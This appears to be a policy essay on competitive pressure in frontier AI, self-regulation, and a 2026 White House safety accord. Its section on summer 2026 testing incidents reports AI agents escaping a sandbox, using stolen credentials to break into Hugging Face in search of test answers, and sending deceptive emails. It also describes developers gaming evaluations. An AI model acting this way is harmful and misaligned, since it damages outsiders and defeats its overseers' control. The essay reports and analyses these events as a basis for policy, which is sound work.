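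2. Caution costs the company that shows it.
3. One careless company can cause the harm, however careful the others are.
4. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

If these four premises are true, good intentions at most companies do not protect the public. Only something that binds all the companies will, such as a statute or an agreement among them that outsiders check. All four are open to objections, some serious.

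### Harm to people outside the deal

A bank that buys access to a model can test it, negotiate terms and stop paying. If a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital, the hospital has none of these options and may never learn which model the criminal used. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone other than the buyer or the seller, so neither has much financial reason to avoid it.

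Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, has argued along these lines for several years. In Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* (2024), he and Blair Levin called for an enforceable agreement on safety standards that would apply to every company. Without one, they expected a "race to the bottom" in which some companies cut corners for profit and the rest of society bears the harm. They commended self-regulation, such as an ethics code signed by Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican, but wanted standards that someone could enforce. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler again argued that AI companies must be made to decide in the public interest. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the White House accord leaves companies free to define how much oversight they get.

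The main objection is that a release may add little to the danger if criminals can already get a similar tool. Models also help outsiders who never pay for them, for example when a volunteer uses one to fix a flaw in software that millions of people run. A company that ignores effects on outsiders will therefore undercount some benefits as well as some harms.

This objection is strong when several other models have already reached the same level of ability, but weak for the first model to reach it. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview carelessly, attackers might have had it for about seven months before they could get a similar tool elsewhere, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its lead.

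### What a month of caution costs

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each finished a model. Each can spend another month testing it or release it now. The table gives their profits in millions of dollars. (The figures are invented.)

| | B tests for a month | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for a month** | A 800, B 800 | A 200, B 1,000 |
| **A releases now** | A 1,000, B 200 | A 400, B 400 |

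Both companies would rather both test (top left) than both release now (bottom right), because two hurried releases leave them with angry customers and expensive repairs. But if B tests, A earns $1 billion by releasing now and only $800 million by testing. If B releases now, A earns $400 million by releasing now and $200 million by testing. Releasing now is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they end up with $400 million each when they could have had $800 million. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless or greedy by ordinary business standards.

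A penalty changes the result if it is large enough. Releasing early gains a company $200 million in either column, so a $300 million fine that is sure to be imposed makes testing the better choice for both. If the authorities catch only half of all early releases, the fine has to exceed $400 million. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A fine of that size would not change either company's decision in this example.

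A promise can also work if the companies can verify it. Suppose each agrees to test for as long as the other does, and an outside checker would expose a breach immediately. A company that cheats would then provoke its rival into releasing too, so it would earn $400 million instead of $1 billion, which is less than the $800 million it would earn by keeping the promise. The check has to be quick, because if the breach stays hidden while a fraction *f* of the profits comes in, cheating earns 1,000*f* + 400(1 − *f*) million dollars, which is more than 800 million once *f* passes two-thirds. A promise that nobody can check doesn't change the payoffs in the original table.

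The companies will also compete again over the next model, which weakens the case for a law. A company that cheats gains $200 million once, but if its rival never trusts it again, it loses $400 million in every later round. Both companies can then have reason to stay cautious without a regulator, provided each values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. That reason disappears if one of them believes the next model will settle the competition for good, because it would expect no later rounds in which to lose money.

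Competitors who put such a promise in writing may have legal trouble. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated and verified pause. But in a September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier companies to agree on a framework for pacing development. Although they had just passed binding laws, they thought such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

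Some caution may not hurt a company's business. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggests that developers will want some kinds of safety anyway, because an unsafe system does not work well in the real world. That is plausible for fixing faults that customers notice, but less plausible for delaying a release by a month to check whether strangers could misuse a model that already works.

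### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes a version with any number of competing teams. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

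Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. Against this, the team accepts a little more risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, *n* being the number of teams. These effects balance when

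*s* = μ / (*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team is fully safe. The table shows the results of this formula, and of the paper's formulas for better-informed teams, for μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
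| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the danger. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that information about capabilities raises it too. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. This is a problem for people who want companies to publish everything about their progress. Evidence that a rival is keeping its safety promises would work differently, though, and the paper suggests building trust and agreements to escape the race.

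The model's assumptions are strict. There is one race, the winner takes everything, only the winner can cause a disaster, and every precaution slows a team down. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that there is also no regulator. Real companies release AI models every few months and several make money at once, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the teams in the model cut safety even though a disaster would wipe out everything the winner stood to gain. A company that can leave part of the damage to outsiders has even less reason to be careful.

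### The July 2026 letter from AI company employees

People inside the companies say they feel this pressure. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

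They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that "intense competitive pressure" made it hard for any company to slow down alone (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

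This is fairly good evidence that caution puts a company at a disadvantage, since the signatories see the decisions being made. But it mostly concerns the speed of research, and a company could train models quickly and still test each one thoroughly before release. Signing also did not commit the signatories' employers to anything. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was full of "doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

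The Next Web reports three objections to the letter. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Critics also suspected large companies of trying to keep out smaller ones. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop."

Sinofsky is right that nobody forces the chief executives to continue. But in the two-company example, a company that waits alone gives up $200 million, and the public gets only half the benefit it would get if both waited, because the rival releases anyway. A sincere executive might therefore ask for a common rule before acting. This doesn't excuse a company for continuing if it believes its own next model could be catastrophic.

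Some politicians have used the letter to support more than it asks for. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from the office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, cites it alongside a demand for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". The signatories asked for help in building tools and left open whether a law should require anyone to use them.

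### Six companies at 95%

Suppose six companies each have a 95% chance of keeping some safety standard for a year, and that their chances are independent. The chance that all six keep it is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74%. Each company looks reliable, yet in roughly one year in four at least one of them fails. For a 95% chance that all six keep the standard, each would need to be about 99.1% reliable.

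The companies are unlikely to fail independently of each other, since they hire from the same pool, use some of the same contractors and react to each other's launches. The chance that all six keep the standard is 95% if they always succeed or fail together, and 70% if no two ever fail in the same year. The chance of at least one failure is therefore between 5% and 30%, and the 26% that comes from assuming independence is near the top of that range.

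Shared pressure makes companies more likely to fail in the same year. Suppose each of six companies keeps the standard 95% of the time on average, but one year in ten is a frantic race in which each company's chance of keeping it drops to 60%. In other years the chance is about 98.9%. All six then keep the standard in about 85% of years, compared with 74% if their failures were independent. But the chance that three or more fail in the same year rises from about 0.2% to 4.6%. Regulators and defenders would probably find three careless releases in one year much harder to handle than one.

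The arithmetic gives the chance of a lapse in standards. The chance of harm is smaller by an unknown amount, because most skipped tests would have found nothing and a careless company with a mediocre model cannot do much damage.

An American law may not be enough either, because the careless company may be abroad. The Hoover Institution paper argues that no jurisdiction can decide alone which capabilities exist. Suppose five American companies are each 95% reliable and a foreign one is 80% reliable. All six keep the standard 62% of the time. A law that raised the American companies to 99% would improve this to 76%, but no American law could bring it above 80%.

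### Promises that a company can take back

Even a company that keeps its promises today may have new managers, less money or a stronger competitor next year. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds. These are the promises that matter most when competition is intense, and the most expensive to keep.

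A company can revise its promises on its own, whereas a legislature has to repeal a law in public, with opponents present. Companies arguably should be able to revise promises they made when they knew less, since a threshold from 2023 may measure the wrong thing in 2026. But the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. A milder remedy would be to let companies revise their promises only after a period of notice, with published reasons.

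### The testing incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking real systems and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software packages. KQED reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials. About 700 agents, copies of the models acting on their own, took part over two and a half days. They reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

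Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Other disclosures followed within weeks. Anthropic reported that a badly configured test environment had let its models reach real systems. Nolan reports that Meta then disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside company's service and made unauthorised changes, after the contractor Irregular misconfigured a test. During tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails.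 The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards.

No American law required the developers to tell the public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". According to KQED, the requirement covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, but not safety evaluations like those OpenAI was running. Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the public could not have obtained it through a records request (CalMatters, 2025).

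Penalties have come more slowly than publicity. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI Following AI Security*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, around the time of reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued on 16 November under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that long predate frontier AI. He is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

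These events strongly support the claim that a company's conduct can harm outsiders, since Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The events give less support to the idea of one careless company among careful ones, because similar failures occurred at three developers and a government institute within a few months, and two of the cases involved the same kind of configuration error. This looks like a weakness in how the whole field ran its tests, which is a reason to doubt the independence assumption in the arithmetic above.

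It is also unclear whether competition contributed to the incidents. OpenAI removed the filters to get an accurate measure of what its models could do, which government testers also ask for. Haste may have made the monitoring worse, but a careful laboratory with no rivals could have made the same mistake.

The companies' voluntary disclosures are the best evidence in their favor. Anthropic and Meta admitted to break-ins when no law required them to, and OpenAI published a technical account. But in OpenAI's main case, the victim had already gone public. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If he is right, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed about a third of the incidents it knew of, and an official with a subpoena obtained the rest. According to Associated Press' *California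 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI says its response has been "extensive and transparent" and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

All of the harm happened during testing, before or apart from any public release, which is awkward for both camps. A rule that a company must submit a model for review 30 days before launch would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and a badly run review could have caused another attack. The incidents better support rules on how companies test and use models internally, and a duty to report accidents, than requiring a licence to release them.

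### Liability, reputation and customers

Opponents of new rules reply that careless companies already face lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers, which would take the place of the fine in the two-company example. City Journal argues that self-regulation offers the best prospect for sensible measures on AI, and CEPA's *A high voltage vision to regulate AI* recommends it partly because both parties in Congress might accept it.

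At least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot when California filed its case. Florida's complaint includes two counts of negligence and two of product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. If judges treat a model as a product, its maker could owe damages for a dangerous defect without any new statute. California's suit also tests whether a company's public promises about safety have legal force, since Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's assurances deceived people. If he wins, breaking such promises will become more expensive, but companies may respond by promising less.

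Liability works best when the victim knows who caused the damage, as Hugging Face now does, and works badly for a hospital that cannot tell which model a criminal used. It also fails for very large harms. Suppose a company with $40 billion in assets takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $40 million. In the two-company example, such a company would still release early to gain $200 million.

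Reputation has some effect. After the attack OpenAI deactivated the research model involved and restricted access to it, Nolan reports, and the company later tightened its test environments. But the public can punish only what it hears about. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three parts: outsiders can see what was done, someone can demand an explanation, and someone can impose consequences. Damage to a company's reputation is one such consequence, but what outsiders can see still depends largely on what the company chooses to publish.

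Customers have stronger reasons to care about dangers to themselves than about dangers to others. A bank does not want an agent that escapes its limits, because the bank's own network might be the next target, so developers who fix that problem will probably win business. The same bank has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack somebody else.

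## The case for a written code, and the White House accord of September 2026

Companies can commit in writing to what they will do before they release a model, which is a middle course between trusting each company's judgment and passing a law. Six companies moved in that direction on 29 September 2026, when they signed a safety accord with President Trump. Supporters of a written code think it is useful even though no authority can fine a company for breaking it.

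### What writing adds without a penalty

Suppose two companies finish equally capable models in the same month. One is on good terms with the White House and the other is quarrelling with it in public. If officials settle each release by phone, they can clear the first model in three days and keep the second waiting for six weeks, and the second company will struggle to show unfair treatment. If a written procedure gives every model 21 days, the second company can cite it, and officials who ignore it will have to explain why.

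A written period also lets companies plan. Developers book computing capacity and schedule customer launches around a date, and they can plan for a 21-day wait much more easily than for one that could last anywhere from 2 to 60 days. According to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), officials and companies were negotiating voluntary standards in July 2026 that would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who gets access to new models in the United States and abroad. A company needs to know these details before it can schedule a release.

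Auditors need written rules even more than companies do. A financial auditor certifies that a company's accounts follow accounting standards, not that the business is sound. Someone hired to audit "safety" without a standard has to invent one and defend it to the client paying for the audit. Anthropic ran into this problem in September, when it conceded that nobody had yet settled what its embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

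Finally, written commitments leave a record. Critics could show that OpenAI's evaluation pilot fell short of Sam Altman's promise of "employee level" access because he had made the promise in public. Academic researchers have scored companies on the eight commitments that developers made to the White House from 2023, which they could not have done if the commitments had been made in phone calls. Companies that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) can still weaken their promises, but they agreed to publish updates giving their reasons if their approach changed.

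All of this helps only if somebody acts on the record. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford applauds companies for making commitments but thinks the commitments are valuable mainly for how they fit with the other ways that industries and governments keep people safe, including ordinary law, which still applies to crimes committed with AI.

### The argument for publication

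A written code can still be secret, like the testing framework that the White House finished in August. Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) quotes a complaint about that framework from Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian think tank. He argues that an evaluation regime is meant to calm fears that models are unsafe, and that this one cannot do so because only the companies know what the government tests and nobody publishes the results. "How will the people know that these models have no major misalignment issues?" he asks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, had made much the same objection, which suggests that people who disagree about whether to regulate AI can agree that the public should see any rules that exist.

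In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An announcement that a model has passed an unknown test is unlikely to reassure many of them.

Publication also lets more people, such as competitors and former employees, notice a breach. If only the company and a few officials know the procedure, only they can tell when the company skips a step, and both may find it embarrassing to mention.

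Some things should stay secret, including the test questions and any finding that would help an attacker. The Seoul commitments, which *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes, have a workable formula. Companies promise public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit to society justifies. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under that formula, the White House could keep its hacking exercises classified and publish the rest of the framework.

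A harder objection is that companies will promise less in public than in private. A developer might tell officials that it will wait 30 days but sign a public code for only 14, because customers and courts could hold it to the public figure. That is a real drawback, but a private promise of 30 days is worth less than it appears, because the company can shorten it without anyone outside the talks finding out.

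### What a code can cost

People who work from a checklist tend to stop when they reach the end of it. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI engineer could have ticked a box marked "isolated test environment" in good faith. A curious tester with free time might have tried to break out of that environment through the service that fetched software packages, but a code that fills testers' time with required steps leaves them less time for such attempts.

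A code that every company must accept will also tend towards what the least willing company will accept. Suppose that six companies each test for 7 days when left alone. Under a shared code, the longest periods they would agree to are 10, 14, 21, 21, 30 and 30 days, and any company that stays out keeps testing for 7. (The figures are invented.)

| Length of test in the code | Companies that sign | Total days of testing, all six | Shortest test |
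|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 6 | 60 | 10 days |
| 14 days | 5 | 77 | 7 days |
| 21 days | 4 | 98 | 7 days |
| 30 days | 2 | 88 | 7 days |

The 21-day code produces the most testing, but it leaves out the two least careful companies. It may still be the better choice if the danger comes mainly from the average company. If one careless release can do most of the damage, the weak code that everyone signs may be better. A company that would have tested for 30 days on its own might also treat a 10-day code as permission to stop early.

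A developer that sees a test's exercises in advance can also train the model to fail them without removing the underlying ability, or use a filter to block those exact requests. A model may even be trained on the test by accident, if published exercises end up in its training data. Evaluators can reduce the problem by keeping the exercises secret and replacing them often.

### What a code for model release has to settle

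The code must first define which models it covers, in a way that a company can apply before testing starts. The computing power used in training is easy to know in advance but is a poor measure of danger, while dangerous abilities show up only in testing. One solution is to use computing power to decide which models get tested, and the test results to decide which get further scrutiny. The code must also specify whether it covers open-weight models, which the August framework reportedly exempts.

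A code should also name the dangers to test for, such as hacking or help with pathogens. For each test, it should specify which version of the model is used, whether the safeguards are on, what tools the model has, and how much computing power it can use on each attempt. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that the 2023 White House commitments left open whether outside experts would test a model immediately before deployment or test an earlier version that might still change. The choice of version can matter a lot. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview was much weaker at hacking than the one that partners received.

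Someone then has to judge the results. In a commentary on the 2023 commitments, NYU Stern, New York University's business school, asked which outside parties would do the testing, whether the government would certify them and what criteria they would use. Three years later there was still no agreed answer. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, proposes that outside scrutiny increase with risk, from the company's own evaluation to assessment by qualified third parties to government testing for the most serious risks. Microsoft wants the law to require government testing before the most advanced models are released, rather than leaving it to a voluntary code.

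The hardest part to negotiate is which test results should delay a release. GovAI found that the 2023 commitments did not explain how red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its faults, would affect the decision to deploy. The commitments also didn't require senior staff to see the results first. A strict code would forbid release above a certain score. A milder one would let the company release the model anyway if its chief executive signed and published an explanation, which would make it hard for the executive to claim ignorance later.

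If a company releases a model in stages, the code should set out how the company chooses the first users and when their early access ends. The code also has to specify whether testing comes before the first stage or only before general release. A hospital that gets the model in the first week needs a tested product as much as the public does a month later.

A code should specify which incidents companies must report, to whom and by when. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is a good argument for including accidents during testing, since it was not reportable under California's law. Near misses are also worth including, because an agent that almost escapes one company's test environment may well escape another's.

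A model can also become more dangerous after release if its developers train it further, connect it to new tools, let it work longer on each problem or relax its filters. If a code applies only to "new models", a company could have a modest version tested and then improve it month by month under the same name. A code could instead require a new test whenever the model's score on an agreed benchmark rises by a set amount, and at least every six months.

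Finally, a code would have to say whether a company "releases" a model when its own staff start using it. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested and were not on sale. But a company cannot test a model without somebody using it, so a ban on all internal use before testing makes no sense. A code could instead apply once a model works without supervision on systems connected to the internet, or once more than a certain number of employees have access. The Seoul commitments cover risks "as appropriate, before and during training", so they apply before release, but each company decides what is appropriate.

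### One clause, drafted two ways

Here is a promise to test before release, in the style of many existing pledges:

> The company will carry out appropriate testing of its most capable models before release and will address any serious risks that it finds.

And here is one that an outsider could check:

> At least 21 days before anyone outside the company can use a covered model, the company will give an evaluator on the published list the version it intends to release. The evaluator will run the current set of 200 hacking exercises once, with safeguards off. If the model completes 100 or more, the company will not offer it to the public until the evaluator confirms in writing that its safeguards meet the published standard. On release, the company will publish the date of submission, the version tested and the evaluator's finding.

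The table compares how the two clauses would apply in six situations.

| What the company does | Vague clause | Checkable clause |
|---|---|---|
| Submits the model 15 days before launch | Kept | Broken |
| Has its own staff run the only tests | Arguably kept | Broken |
| Tests in March, then releases a stronger version in April | Arguably kept | Broken |
| Finds strong hacking ability, adds a filter and never tests the filter | Arguably kept | Broken |
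| Submits on time, sees the model complete 99 exercises and releases it | Arguably kept | Kept |
| Releases a model that is poor at hacking but gives real help with pathogens | Arguably broken | Kept |

The vague clause depends on the words "appropriate" and "serious", which the company will interpret for itself. A journalist could check part of the other clause by comparing two published dates. But the last row shows an advantage of vagueness, since a general promise covers dangers that nobody thought to list. A good code would probably set checkable steps for known risks and a general duty for the rest.

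The checkable clause specifies 200 exercises and a single run because luck affects the score. Suppose the threshold is half and a model completes 55% of such exercises on average, so it should exceed the threshold. With only 20 exercises, the model will score below the threshold about 25% of the time. If the company may take the test three times and count the lowest score, the chance rises to about 58%. With 200 exercises and one attempt, it is about 7%. (These figures treat the exercises as equally hard and independent of each other.) A drafter who left out the number of attempts would unintentionally make the rule much weaker.

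### What the six companies signed

The White House calls the agreement the Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI of every kind, but the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is two pages long, and one page is for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Trump signed the accord along with Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, and Elon Musk for xAI. Chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that xAI is now part of SpaceX, which is why later announcements list SpaceX instead. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in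 May, did not sign the accord.

The preamble makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The companies then commit to four "layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
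2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

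Parts of the accord are better than critics might expect. Its controls apply during training, well before a test shortly before launch would take place, and its wording on unintended hacking directly addresses the summer's incidents. The board committee could also be valuable, because under the fourth layer the teams that run the controls report to directors as well as to managers, who may want to protect a launch. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face attack, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

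The main weakness is the phrase "operating as intended", because the company decides what each control is intended to do. If a control requires only that one employee read the logs every Friday, and the employee does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the control is operating as intended. This supports Wheeler's complaint that the companies define their own oversight.

As a code for model release, the accord settles very little:

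| Matter | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| Models covered | "Frontier models", with no definition |
| Tests | Monitoring in named risk areas, but no particular test |
| Who judges | An internal team, then an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Result that delays release | None; the company must fix problems |
| Staged access | Nothing |
| Incident reports | Reports to a board committee, none to government or the public |
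| Later changes to a model | Monitoring continues during deployment, with no point at which a new test is due |
| Internal use | Monitoring during training, with no conditions on use by staff |

The accord is written and public but not enforceable, so it does well on two of the three measures that apply to all these arrangements. Trump posted it on his social network the same day, which makes it more open than the August framework, though none of the four layers requires a company to publish an audit. Duball reports that nobody announced a way to make companies comply.

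### The deadlines and the task force

The accord contained no dates. Those came in early December from a task force that the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, which had formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. Task force officials met the six companies, and the White House then published the following commitments, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

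| Deadline | Each company's commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent directors to check compliance |

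These dates make the accord easier to check, since a company will either have hired an auditor by December 31 or not. But the companies commit only to starting work, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for completing an audit. The order of the dates is also awkward. Companies must hire auditors a month before they are required to have minimum standards for the auditors to use. The first board meetings, which the companies only "aim" to hold, will probably take place before there is an audit to discuss.

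Anthropic and OpenAI have less to do than the others because they had already let in outside evaluators during the autumn. It is less clear whether a group like METR, which studies particular risks, counts as the "external auditor" in the December list, although the accord itself allows an "auditor or evaluator".

The task force's role so far has been to agree dates with the companies and announce them. It cannot punish a company that misses one, but it can ask all six the same question on the same day. A company with no auditor on 1 January would have to explain why to the director of national intelligence. A few companies that want the government's goodwill may take that seriously.

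### What supporters and critics made of it

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He argued that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance welcomed the accord as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump's argument about complexity gives self-policing only limited support, because the accord itself relies on outsiders to examine the controls.

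Two signatories were more modest about the pact. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", and Zuckerberg told reporters it was a start and not the only thing they would ever do.

Outside experts disagreed about how far to trust the companies. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord's intention balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents, and expected the consequences of such failures to grow as models improve. Rugaber and colleagues, who quote both, add that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. This fits the worry that a code every company will sign adds little to what they already do. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center,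 said that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Cato's Londoño had attacked the unpublished August framework, but in October he treated the public accord more kindly. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. His two positions are consistent if he objects more to secrecy than to voluntariness. The accord also avoids Americans for Responsible Innovation's complaint about a hidden rulebook, but it lacks the enforceable rules the group wants.

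A more useful criticism predates the accord. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, about the June executive order, distinguishes voluntary government review from independent self-regulation by an industry. The nonprofit has an interest in the distinction because it runs schemes of the second kind, including one for American advertising, but the distinction is still useful here. In the advertising scheme, a body separate from the advertiser hears complaints and publishes its decisions. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and no common body compares the results. The regular meetings on standards could lead to such a body if the companies wanted one.

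### How a voluntary code acquires legal force

A company can make a voluntary code binding by writing it into a contract. A bank that buys access to a model might require the developer to follow the code and to pay damages if it does not. The federal government could do the same as a customer, with a stronger remedy. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, and the Justice Department has used the act against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity. But contracts bind only companies that want the business, and an outsider, such as a hospital, usually cannot enforce a contract it did not sign.

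Laws against deceptive practices cover promises companies make to the public. IAPP's *Spilling the tea on AI accountability* argues that although the 2023 White House commitments looked nonbinding, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and similar state authorities could enforce them as representations in commerce. When a company breaks a promise that mattered to customers, the usual first step is for the FTC to obtain an order. If the company then violates the order, it can face large penalties. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

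This route works much better for precise promises. A prosecutor can prove that a company did not submit a model 21 days before launch, but would struggle to prove that its controls were not "robust". The route also depends on someone wanting to bring the case. When Trump listed agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball notes, not the FTC. The administration knows that the FTC has this power, since Ferguson, one of the task force's vice chairs, became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. State attorneys general can sue without the administration's permission, as California's suit against OpenAI shows.

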